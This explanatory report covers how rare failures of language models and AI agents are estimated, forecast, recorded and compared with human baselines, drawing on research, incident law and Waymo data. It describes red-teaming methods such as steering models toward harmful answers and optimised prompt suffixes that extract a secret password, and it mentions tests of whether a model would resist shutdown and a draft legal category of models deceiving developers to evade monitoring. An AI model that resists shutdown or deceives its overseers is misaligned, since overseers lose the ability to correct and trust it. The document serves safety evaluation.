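A language model may answer the same query differently each time, so every query has its own probability of failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

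To measure these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and each of those 200 is 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is 200 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

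Angell and colleagues report that the method matched plain sampling's results using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. But they left out queries for which 10,000 plain samples had produced no harmful answer, so the comparison is little evidence of how well the method estimates the rarest failures. The method also requires access to the model's internals and relies on another model to classify answers as harmful, so that model's errors affect the estimate.

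Rewording a query can change its estimated failure rate more than sampling error does. Researchers had a language model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of users phrase the request in their own way.

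Another approach is to sample only from the original model and spend more effort on answers that have started to go wrong. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do this by pausing the model at intervals. Suppose it has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 1%, and two of them look suspicious. The software copies these two until there are 50, and keeps a random 50 of the other 98. Each suspicious copy now has a weight of 0.04% and each of the others 1.96%, so the total for each group is unchanged. The model then continues all 100 separately, and the copies diverge because its next words are partly random. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that turn out to be harmful. It is correct on average even if the software is bad at spotting suspicious beginnings, but single runs are then unreliable.

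The researchers tested their method on a small model that writes children's stories, using one opening that led to a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. This reference figure comes from about a million plain samples, only 13 of which were toxic, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. The three best versions of their method gave averages between 1.2 and 1.3 in 100,000, and the method of Angell and colleagues gave 1.7. All of these lie within the interval, so it is unclear which was closest to the true probability. The best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and its estimates varied from run to run by more than the probability itself.

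The new method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the tests. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their existing samples. At the lowest threshold, the methods that sample from an altered model gave estimates about 60% too low, because their samples were concentrated on the original, narrower kind of failure. The new method's estimates were off by 1% to 14%. A retailer that later decides to count partial refunds as failures could have the same problem if it reuses its old test results.

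*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines estimators for even rarer answers, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The paper proposes a scoring rule for comparing these estimators, since an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate wastes an auditor's time.

### Forecasting the worst queries

Importance sampling can measure the risk of queries the testers have, but a deployed model will receive many others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the riskiest ones in a large deployment. The method works as follows:

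1. Draw m queries at random from the kind of traffic that the model will receive.
2. For each query, estimate its elicitation probability p, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p, from −2.63 at one in a million to −1.93 at one in 1,000 and 0.37 at one half.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share of all queries that score above it as S = i ÷ (m + 1).
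5. Fit a straight line through these ten points: ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
6. Set S = 1 ÷ n and solve for the score that one query in n will exceed: ψ = −(ln n + b) ÷ a.
7. Convert this score back to a probability.

Jones and colleagues print the formula in step 6 with the opposite sign for b, which does not follow from their equation for the line. They do not state the rule in step 4, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the rule fits the published graph.

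Suppose a tester tries 999 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 0.1%, the tenth highest is 0.01%, and all ten scores lie on a straight line. The value of −ln p then falls by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, which gives this forecast:

| One query in | has an elicitation probability of at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
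| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 5.4% | Forecast |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the maximum of their scores tends towards the Gumbel type, for which the line is nearly straight at high scores.

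From the line, a developer can forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query in a deployment, or the share of queries above some threshold. It also helps to forecast the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment shows the behaviour, which is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The probability that at least one query elicits a failure can be high even if no single query is likely to. If each of 10 million queries has a one in 10 million chance of eliciting the failure, the probability of at least one failure is about 63%.

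### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers measured the probability that each of four Claude models would give a particular harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

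The forecast of the worst query's elicitation probability was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With 1,000 test queries, the forecast's average error fell to about 1.3 orders of magnitude.

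The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Its forecasts were more accurate when the researchers counted any answer that contained a key piece of information, instead of one exact sentence. The average error was then 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the deployments in this test had at most 10,000 queries and the probabilities being forecast were higher. In multiple-choice tests of whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose actions such as resisting a shutdown, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

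These experiments reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to billions of queries, but they did not test this because of the cost. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not measure what happens when traffic changes.

### Why a forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on messages that users had sent to chatbots and that a filter had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that each model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast for the worst message was too low. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

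They divide the forecast error into several parts. One is noise from the random choice of test queries, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high in setups like that of Jones and colleagues. Another comes from assuming that the highest scores grow in a straight line. The forecast is too low if they grow faster than that and too high if they grow more slowly. A third arises when a rare, dangerous kind of query occurs in deployment but not in the test, which lowers the forecast.

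Testers cannot easily check for curvature, because extreme-value methods use only the small part of a sample that carries information about the extremes (*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, 2026). Here, that part is ten queries out of 1,000. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that estimating the tail's shape from language-model scores can produce false positives.

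A missing kind of query is a more serious problem, because the scores for common queries may give no information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum showed this with a model that had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts had endings that a computer search had optimised to extract the password. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Jones and colleagues may have got underestimates less often partly because their queries for each substance mostly came from one set of instructions to one language model, and so were probably more alike than messages from real users.

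Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The forecast was accurate, but they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. They showed that the method can forecast the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting the risk of new requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the highest risk. A verifier should be cautious about such a model, because training against a risk score can improve the score without making the model safer. The researchers therefore checked longer replies they had not used in training. One original model revealed the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, and the trained version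 revealed it in none.

### Errors in the traffic model

The retailer has to estimate the share of manipulation attempts in its traffic, and this estimate is itself uncertain. If staff read 10,000 random conversations and recognise 10 attempts, the estimated share is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. When the test results are weighted by this share, that interval alone gives a range of 5 to 18 wrongful refunds per million conversations. Staff will also miss some of the most convincing lies, so the true share is probably higher than their estimate.

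Forecasts of the worst query are even more sensitive to the traffic model. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and still differ by any amount in their most extreme scores if the deployment is large enough. A test set that closely matches real traffic by this measure may therefore still make the forecast much too low. In the password experiment, taking test prompts only from the mildest group more than quadrupled the squared error.

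### Errors in the simulator and the judge

Testers can repeat the failed tests on the real system to find failures that occur only in the simulator. If only 40 of the retailer's 50 failures recur with real software and human actors, the estimate falls from 10 to 8 per million.

Checking for real failures that the simulator misses takes far more work. Suppose the testers repeat 300 of the 4,950 manipulation tests that the agent passed in simulation, and it passes them all. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the agent could still fail up to 1% of the passed tests in reality, which would add about 10 wrongful refunds per million and more than double the estimate. Testers often repeat only the failures, since those are few and interesting, but this can only lower the estimate, so they should also repeat a random sample of the passes.

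The person or program that judges the results can also make both kinds of mistake. If it wrongly marks one good conversation in 1,000 as a failure, there will be about five false failures among the 5,000 tests of other traffic. Each has a weight of 1.998, so together they add about 1,000 per million to an estimate that would otherwise be 10. Reading every reported failure solves this. If the judge misses a fifth of the real failures, the estimate is too low by a fifth, and nobody will notice unless someone also reads conversations that passed.

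Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing failures can itself be dangerous. The retailer can give its agent a copy of the payment system that moves no money, but the copy has to respond exactly as the real one does, with the same delays and errors.

Published work on language models has mostly measured single answers to single queries. A conversation with the refund agent has several turns, and each customer message depends on the agent's last reply. Angell and colleagues suggest using a model of the user to extend importance sampling to such conversations. An unrealistic simulated customer could then be another source of error.

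### Attackers who adapt

Fraudsters adapt once the agent is in use, but all of these methods assume that traffic stays stable. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts cover only attackers who do not adapt.

Adaptation can raise both the number of attempts and their success rate. If someone publishes a trick that works half the time, and all of the retailer's 1,000 monthly manipulators switch to it, wrongful refunds rise from 10 to 500 per million conversations. If the trick also attracts 4,000 new manipulators, the rate rises to about 2,500. No weighting of the original tests could have predicted this, because the trick may not have been in use when the retailer collected its logs.

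Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. When one success is enough to cause the harm, as with a leaked password, the verifier should therefore ask for the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the number of attempts the system allows.

An estimate for adversarial cases is best stated with its conditions, for example that a named set of tricks succeeds 1% of the time and that customers make 1,000 attempts a month. The retailer can then calculate how many wrongful refunds to expect if either number rises, and monitor both after release.

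## Recording incidents so that they can be counted

After release, the retailer can compare its forecast of about 13.9 wrongful refunds a month with the number it finds. The comparison is useful only if staff use one definition of a wrongful refund, record each case they find in the same form, and can roughly estimate how many they miss.

### What a record should contain

Suppose a member of staff writes "agent paid for a lamp that never came back". A year later, nobody can work out from this note which version of the agent was running, whether the conversation was inside the domain, or how often customers ask such questions. A usable record of the same invented event might look like this:

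| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | R-0317, with no related records |
| Time | 14 March, 16:05. Found on 26 March |
| Versions | Agent 4.2, language classifier 1.7, refund policy of 1 February |
| Users | Inside the domain: logged in to her own account |
| Languages | Outside: she began in Spanish and switched to Catalan |
| Tasks | Inside: a question about returning a lamp |
| Tools | Inside: order lookup and refund request |
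| Payment limit | Inside: $38, the price she paid |
| Data access | Inside: her own order from February |
| Human approval | Inside: not needed for $50 or less |
| Exit behaviour | Failed: the classifier took the Catalan for Spanish, so the agent did not hand over to staff |
| What the system did | Read "may I return it?" as "I have returned it" and paid the refund |
| What people did | No member of staff saw the conversation |
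| Harm | $38 |
| Potential harm | $150, from three refunds of $50 to one customer in 30 days |
| How the retailer found out | A stock check found no returned lamp |
| Exposure in March | 1,000,000 conversations, about 600 of them partly in Catalan |

The record has two dates because 12 days passed before anyone noticed the mistake. If the retailer counts March's incidents on 1 April, it will miss those that nobody has found yet, so the latest month will tend to look safer than it was.

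Staff should record the actual conditions of each incident, such as the dollar amount, as well as whether it fell inside or outside the operational design domain. If the retailer later lowers its approval limit to $30, it can then sort the old records again under the new rule.

Staff need a fixed rule for potential harm, or a cautious reviewer and a relaxed one will count different numbers of significant incidents. In the lamp example, the potential harm is the most that the payment system would have let this customer collect without approval. If the agent tries to pay $5,000 and the payment system refuses, staff enter $5,000 as potential harm, because only one safeguard prevented the loss.

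How incidents are discovered also affects the count. If the retailer starts checking its stock weekly instead of monthly, it will find more wrongful refunds even if the agent has not changed. Sometimes an outsider is better placed to notice incidents, as when cameras on school buses detected robotaxis passing the buses.

The retailer also has to decide what counts as one incident. A fraudster who uses the same trick in three conversations causes three wrongful refunds, and a rate per conversation should include all three. Linking the records shows an investigator that the refunds probably have one cause.

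The incident record should include exposure, because it is hard to reconstruct after the logs are gone. Exposure should cover the same period and software version as the incident. The retailer should count all conversations and also those in the particular situation, here the ones partly in Catalan.

### What the law requires companies to report

The lamp refund would not trigger any of the main legal duties to report AI incidents, which concern more serious harm. The most detailed of these rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, requires named companies to report crashes. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in their domain, and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person supervises. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, and California's SB 53 covers frontier developers,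 the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who must report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | A crash with the system engaged at any time from 30 seconds before impact, if it meets a threshold of harm or damage | Five days for serious crashes. For lesser crashes of automated driving systems, the 15th of the next month | Manufacturers and operators on NHTSA's list | Most of each report |
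| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, and two for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Providers of high-risk systems | The Act does not require publication of the reports |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery. 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developers | An anonymised yearly summary |

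NHTSA's five-day deadline applies if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or any vehicle in the crash hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, it also applies if a vehicle has to be towed. Other crashes of these systems require a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

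The definitions prevent some ways of avoiding a report. A car that swerves and makes two others collide has been in a crash under the order, even if nothing touched it. Switching the system off ten seconds before impact does not remove the duty to report. That duty begins when the company hears an allegation, even an unverified one.

The form asks whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, but the company may claim that the answer is confidential. If it does, an outside verifier cannot tell whether the system failed under its stated conditions or failed to detect that it had left them. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA declined to require more detail about the domain and rejected requests to add near misses and mileage. The agency described the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for finding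 defects, and it can ask for more information when it investigates.

Companies do not yet have to meet most of the EU's requirements for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. The article allows a provider to send an incomplete first report and add the details later. Wei and Heim suggest in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) that this may suit severe AI incidents, since complex systems take time to investigate.

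In California, developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public may also do so. Under the enacted text, reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack, a report includes the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not have to include the model's version, conditions of use or exposure, so an incident rate cannot be calculated from these reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date of the first summary.

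The types of event that SB 53 addresses are clearest from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July 2025. That draft listed four:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death, injury or financial damage;
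- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this.

Legislators later changed parts of the bill, so the list is only a guide to the law's wording. In the draft, theft of model weights and deception counted as incidents even if nobody was hurt.

The UN's rules for automated driving, which require monitoring of vehicles in service, are not yet in force but will take effect as UN Regulation No. 185. The UN's vehicle forum voted for them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

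According to GlobalAutoRegs, an annex covers the occurrences that manufacturers must report. The reporting templates and the thresholds for a critical occurrence are in a separate draft guidance document. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date for the guidance, so the reporting duty could take effect before the countries have agreed on how to interpret it.

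### How other industries designed their reporting systems

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems along seven dimensions. They drew these from the literature and from nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table applies the dimensions to NHTSA's order and to NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System.

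| Dimension | NHTSA's crash order | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal: learning or accountability | Mainly accountability, by finding defects | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, to their regulator | People who work in aviation, to an agency that does not regulate them |
| Type of incident: safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety |
| How far the risk developed: hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Crashes with harm or damage | Hazards and near misses as well |
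| Enforcement: mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity: open, confidential or anonymous | Open | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Publication, investigation and possibly a recall | NASA removes names and shares the lessons |

Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals need different designs. A pilot who expects a fine will not volunteer a mistake. With some exceptions, the US aviation regulator cannot base penalties on reports to NASA, which has received more than 2 million. NASA also runs a confidential scheme of the same design for near misses on trains, but it did much worse. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective.

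Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join a voluntary scheme as readily as airlines did, because the developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. The agreements with trade unions that support some aviation schemes would also be hard to copy in the AI industry, which has almost no unions.

Near misses can make up most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, about 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% caused major harm.

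Vague thresholds and exemptions lead companies to report less. Some US states did not require a company to disclose a data breach if the stolen data were encrypted. Companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A retailer whose policy exempted refunds "the customer requested in good faith" could miss mistakes like the lamp in the same way.

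Companies may also record less if they fear a court will see what they write. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law protected the report from disclosure in lawsuits. A blank field for potential harm may therefore reflect legal advice as much as carelessness.

### Why public collections cannot give rates

Several organisations keep public records of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database invites the public to submit cases, and its editors filter and publish them. The AIAAIC repository works in a similar way. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, searches the web for media reports of incidents and classifies them.

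An event has to attract attention before it can enter such a collection. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine is likely to appear in the news, but a refund agent that overpays a customer by $38 is unlikely to. Wei and Heim note that most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society, and that industry and government have not supported these databases the way they have supported the national collection of dam incidents.

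If a collection lists 200 chatbot incidents one year and 400 the next, the systems may have become worse, or twice as many people may have used them. Journalists may also have taken more interest, several people may have submitted the same event, or the editors may have widened their definition. Nobody can separate these explanations because the collection does not include the number of conversations. According to Wei and Heim, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, so two collections may use different definitions.

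A mandatory register has some of the same problems. NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,704 for driver assistance, which is already in millions of vehicles. These figures don't show that driver assistance is safer, because its reporting threshold is higher and most of the cars are privately owned, so the manufacturer may never hear of a crash. NHTSA warns in its guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a company with good remote monitoring may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

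Companies have sometimes filed crashes under the wrong type of system, and several reports may describe one crash. NHTSA adds an identifier to link such reports, but the link can fail if a vehicle number is missing. In June 2025, the amended order changed the reporting thresholds and stopped covering some minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car. A fall in the count after that date may therefore be unrelated to safety.

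Public collections are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. For example, Wei and Heim mention an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. A retailer that reads about this case can check that its agent's account has no permission to delete orders, and add a test. Researchers have also used the databases to sort incidents into types. A single well-documented case is enough for these purposes, however many similar ones are missing.

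### How many incidents go unreported

A count of reported incidents can be too low by a factor of 100. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration, and that hospitals were less likely to report the more serious ones. The figure no longer describes the system, because Congress made some hospital reports mandatory in 1990.

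Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers now submit 90% of the device reports in the agency's central database, because the law requires them to. A manufacturer can report only what it hears about. If a nurse replaces a faulty pump and tells nobody, the manufacturer's duty to report never begins. The maker of a language model similarly depends on its business customers to tell it about incidents.

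Collecting reports from more sources can improve coverage. Wei and Heim (2025), in the longer version of their paper, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US aviation regulator's database. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Employees of the air traffic service supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that had already arrived by other routes.

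### Estimating the missing incidents from two sources

The overlap between two sources gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose the retailer's stock checks find 40 wrongful refunds over seven months and an audit of payments over the same period finds 30. Staff compare order numbers and find 12 cases on both lists, so they know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 wrongful refunds.

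The audit found 12 of the 40 cases from the stock checks, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 30 cases are 30% of the total, which must be about 100. In general,

estimated total = cases in the first source × cases in the second ÷ cases in both

= 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

About 42 wrongful refunds are therefore missing from both lists. The estimate is rough because there are so few cases. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to about 97, with a 95% interval from about 65 to 129.

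The forecast of 13.9 a month amounts to about 97 over seven months. The retailer might have concluded from the 58 known cases alone that its tests had overstated the risk.

The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a case no more or less likely to be on the other. This is often untrue in practice because some incidents are easier for both sources to find. Suppose there are 100 wrongful refunds, half of them large, and each source finds 60% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones. Each list will have about 35 cases, with about 18.5 on both, and the formula gives 35 × 35 ÷ 18.5, or about 66. The retailer would think it had missed about 15 cases when it had missed nearly 50.

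Treating large and small refunds separately would solve this in principle, but each source would have only about five small refunds. The two lists would probably have none of these in common, so the estimate would require dividing by zero.

The estimate can also be too high. If staff close each case after a stock check and the auditors skip closed cases, the overlap might fall from 12 to three, raising the estimate from 100 to 400. Poor records can also raise it. If missing order numbers hide four of the 12 matches, the estimate becomes 150. Both sources must also cover the same period and use the same definition, and neither should include correct refunds.

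Outsiders would find it hard to apply the method to NHTSA's data. Severe crashes are likely to appear in both that data and police records, the obvious second source, so the estimate would tend to be too low. Matching records is also difficult because the public files omit the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number.

The retailer can make its sources independent by choosing the cases for one of them at random. If auditors thoroughly check a random tenth of all refunds, every wrongful refund has the same chance of being on their list, whether or not the stock checks found it. If the auditors found ten wrongful refunds, the retailer could estimate a total of about 100 without using the formula. If the stock checks had found only three of those ten, the retailer could also estimate that its routine records capture about 30% of cases. Neither figure accounts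 for lies convincing enough to fool a thorough auditor.

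## Calculating incident rates and comparing them with a baseline

Suppose the agent handles 1 million conversations in one month, and the retailer's auditors check every refund it paid and find 14 wrongful ones. The rate is 14 per million conversations, very close to the forecast of 13.9. The retailer still has to find out how much of that agreement is luck, and whether its human staff would have done better.

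### Choosing the exposure

Exposure should count the occasions when the hazard can arise. Miles suit a hazard that can arise almost anywhere, such as being hit from behind by another driver, but not one that arises only in particular encounters, such as with a stopped school bus or a railway crossing with flashing lights.

A hypothetical robotaxi fleet drives a million miles in each of two cities. In the first, its cars meet 10,000 flashing crossings and fail to stop at two. In the second, they meet 500 and fail to stop at one. The first city looks twice as dangerous per mile, but the cars fail at only 1 in 5,000 crossings there, compared with 1 in 500 in the second. Three failures are too few to establish which city has the higher failure rate, but engineers relying on the rate per mile would have focused on the wrong city.

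The incidents and the exposure must also cover the same activity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to a human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. The paper advises caution about this comparison. The miles are all from California, while the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses and software faults that a human driver would not report to the police.

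### The rate and its interval

If incidents occur independently, at a steady average of μ a month, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly k of them in a month:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ ÷ k!

A 95% interval contains the averages that are reasonably compatible with the count. Here it runs from about 7.7 to 23.5 wrongful refunds per million conversations. If the true average were 7.7, the retailer would have a 2.5% chance of finding 14 or more, and if it were 23.5, a 2.5% chance of finding 14 or fewer. Software calculates the limits from the chi-squared distribution. For a count of k, the lower limit is half the 2.5% point with 2k degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half the 97.5% point with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom.

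The audit result is consistent with the forecast of 13.9 wrongful refunds per million conversations, but it would also be consistent with a forecast of 8 or 23. Ten such months, with 140 wrongful refunds in 10 million conversations, would narrow the interval to 11.8–16.5 per million. The interval is too narrow if incidents cluster, as when one fraudster obtains several of the refunds.

To compare the agent with its staff, the retailer needs the staff's record in similar conversations. Suppose staff handled 2 million conversations and paid 60 wrongful refunds, or 30 per million. The agent handled a third of all the conversations, so if it were no better than the staff, it would be expected to have paid about 25 of the 74 wrongful refunds, and the chance of it paying 14 or fewer would be less than 1%. The comparison would still be unfair if staff had received more of the disputed orders.

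### Matching a human baseline

The best-developed comparisons of this kind are for robotaxis. Waymo, whose robotaxis carry passengers in several US cities, publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, and have submitted it to a journal.

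| What has to match | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | All driverless miles to June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
| Severity | Crashes with an injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment | Crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police |
| Place | The same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most | The same urban areas |
| Roads | No freeways | No freeways |
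| Unreported human crashes | Raises the human injury rate to allow for them | Removes robotaxi crashes that a person would probably not have reported |

The right baseline depends heavily on where the fleet drives. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, its baseline should be 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A fleet with three crashes per million miles is 7% worse than the human average but about 38% better than the baseline adjusted for location.

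The incident rate and the baseline must also use the same unit. Waymo cites national figures for 2022 of about 5.9 million police-reported crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. This is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each crash of one of its own cars, so the comparable figure is 3.3. A fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would look almost 80% worse if it were compared with 1.9.

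Police never hear of many crashes. Waymo assumes that this is true of 32% of injury crashes. The reported ones are then 68% of the total, so the true rate is 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.47, times the reported rate. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. It does not correct for under-reporting of serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the human drivers' rates for those outcomes are probably too low.

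Teoh and colleagues instead read the reports that companies had sent to NHTSA. The 1,692 records described 977 separate incidents. The researchers removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car, and another two with incomplete descriptions. For the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no company name on its side and no expensive sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer, and the answer was yes or maybe for 22% of the incidents.

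This method depends on the researchers' judgement, and they call it unsustainable as fleets grow. But it avoids the assumption that unreported human crashes resemble the minor ones that companies report.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The counts below were calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes. The last column applies the Poisson method to those counts and treats the human rate as exact. This is reasonable because the human figures come from billions of miles of driving, and Waymo calculates that the interval hardly changes once human mileage exceeds 100 million.

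| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These intervals allow for chance but not for errors in the baseline. Without the correction for under-reporting, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The serious-injury count could also miss cases, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot obtain the police report in time. Three additional serious-injury cases would lower the reduction from 95% to about 90%.

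Waymo's employees have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (interval 87% to 99%).

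The independent study found a smaller reduction for a broader range of crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. By the Poisson method, 64 crashes are compatible with a reduction of about 60% to 76%. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 139 of its driverless crashes.

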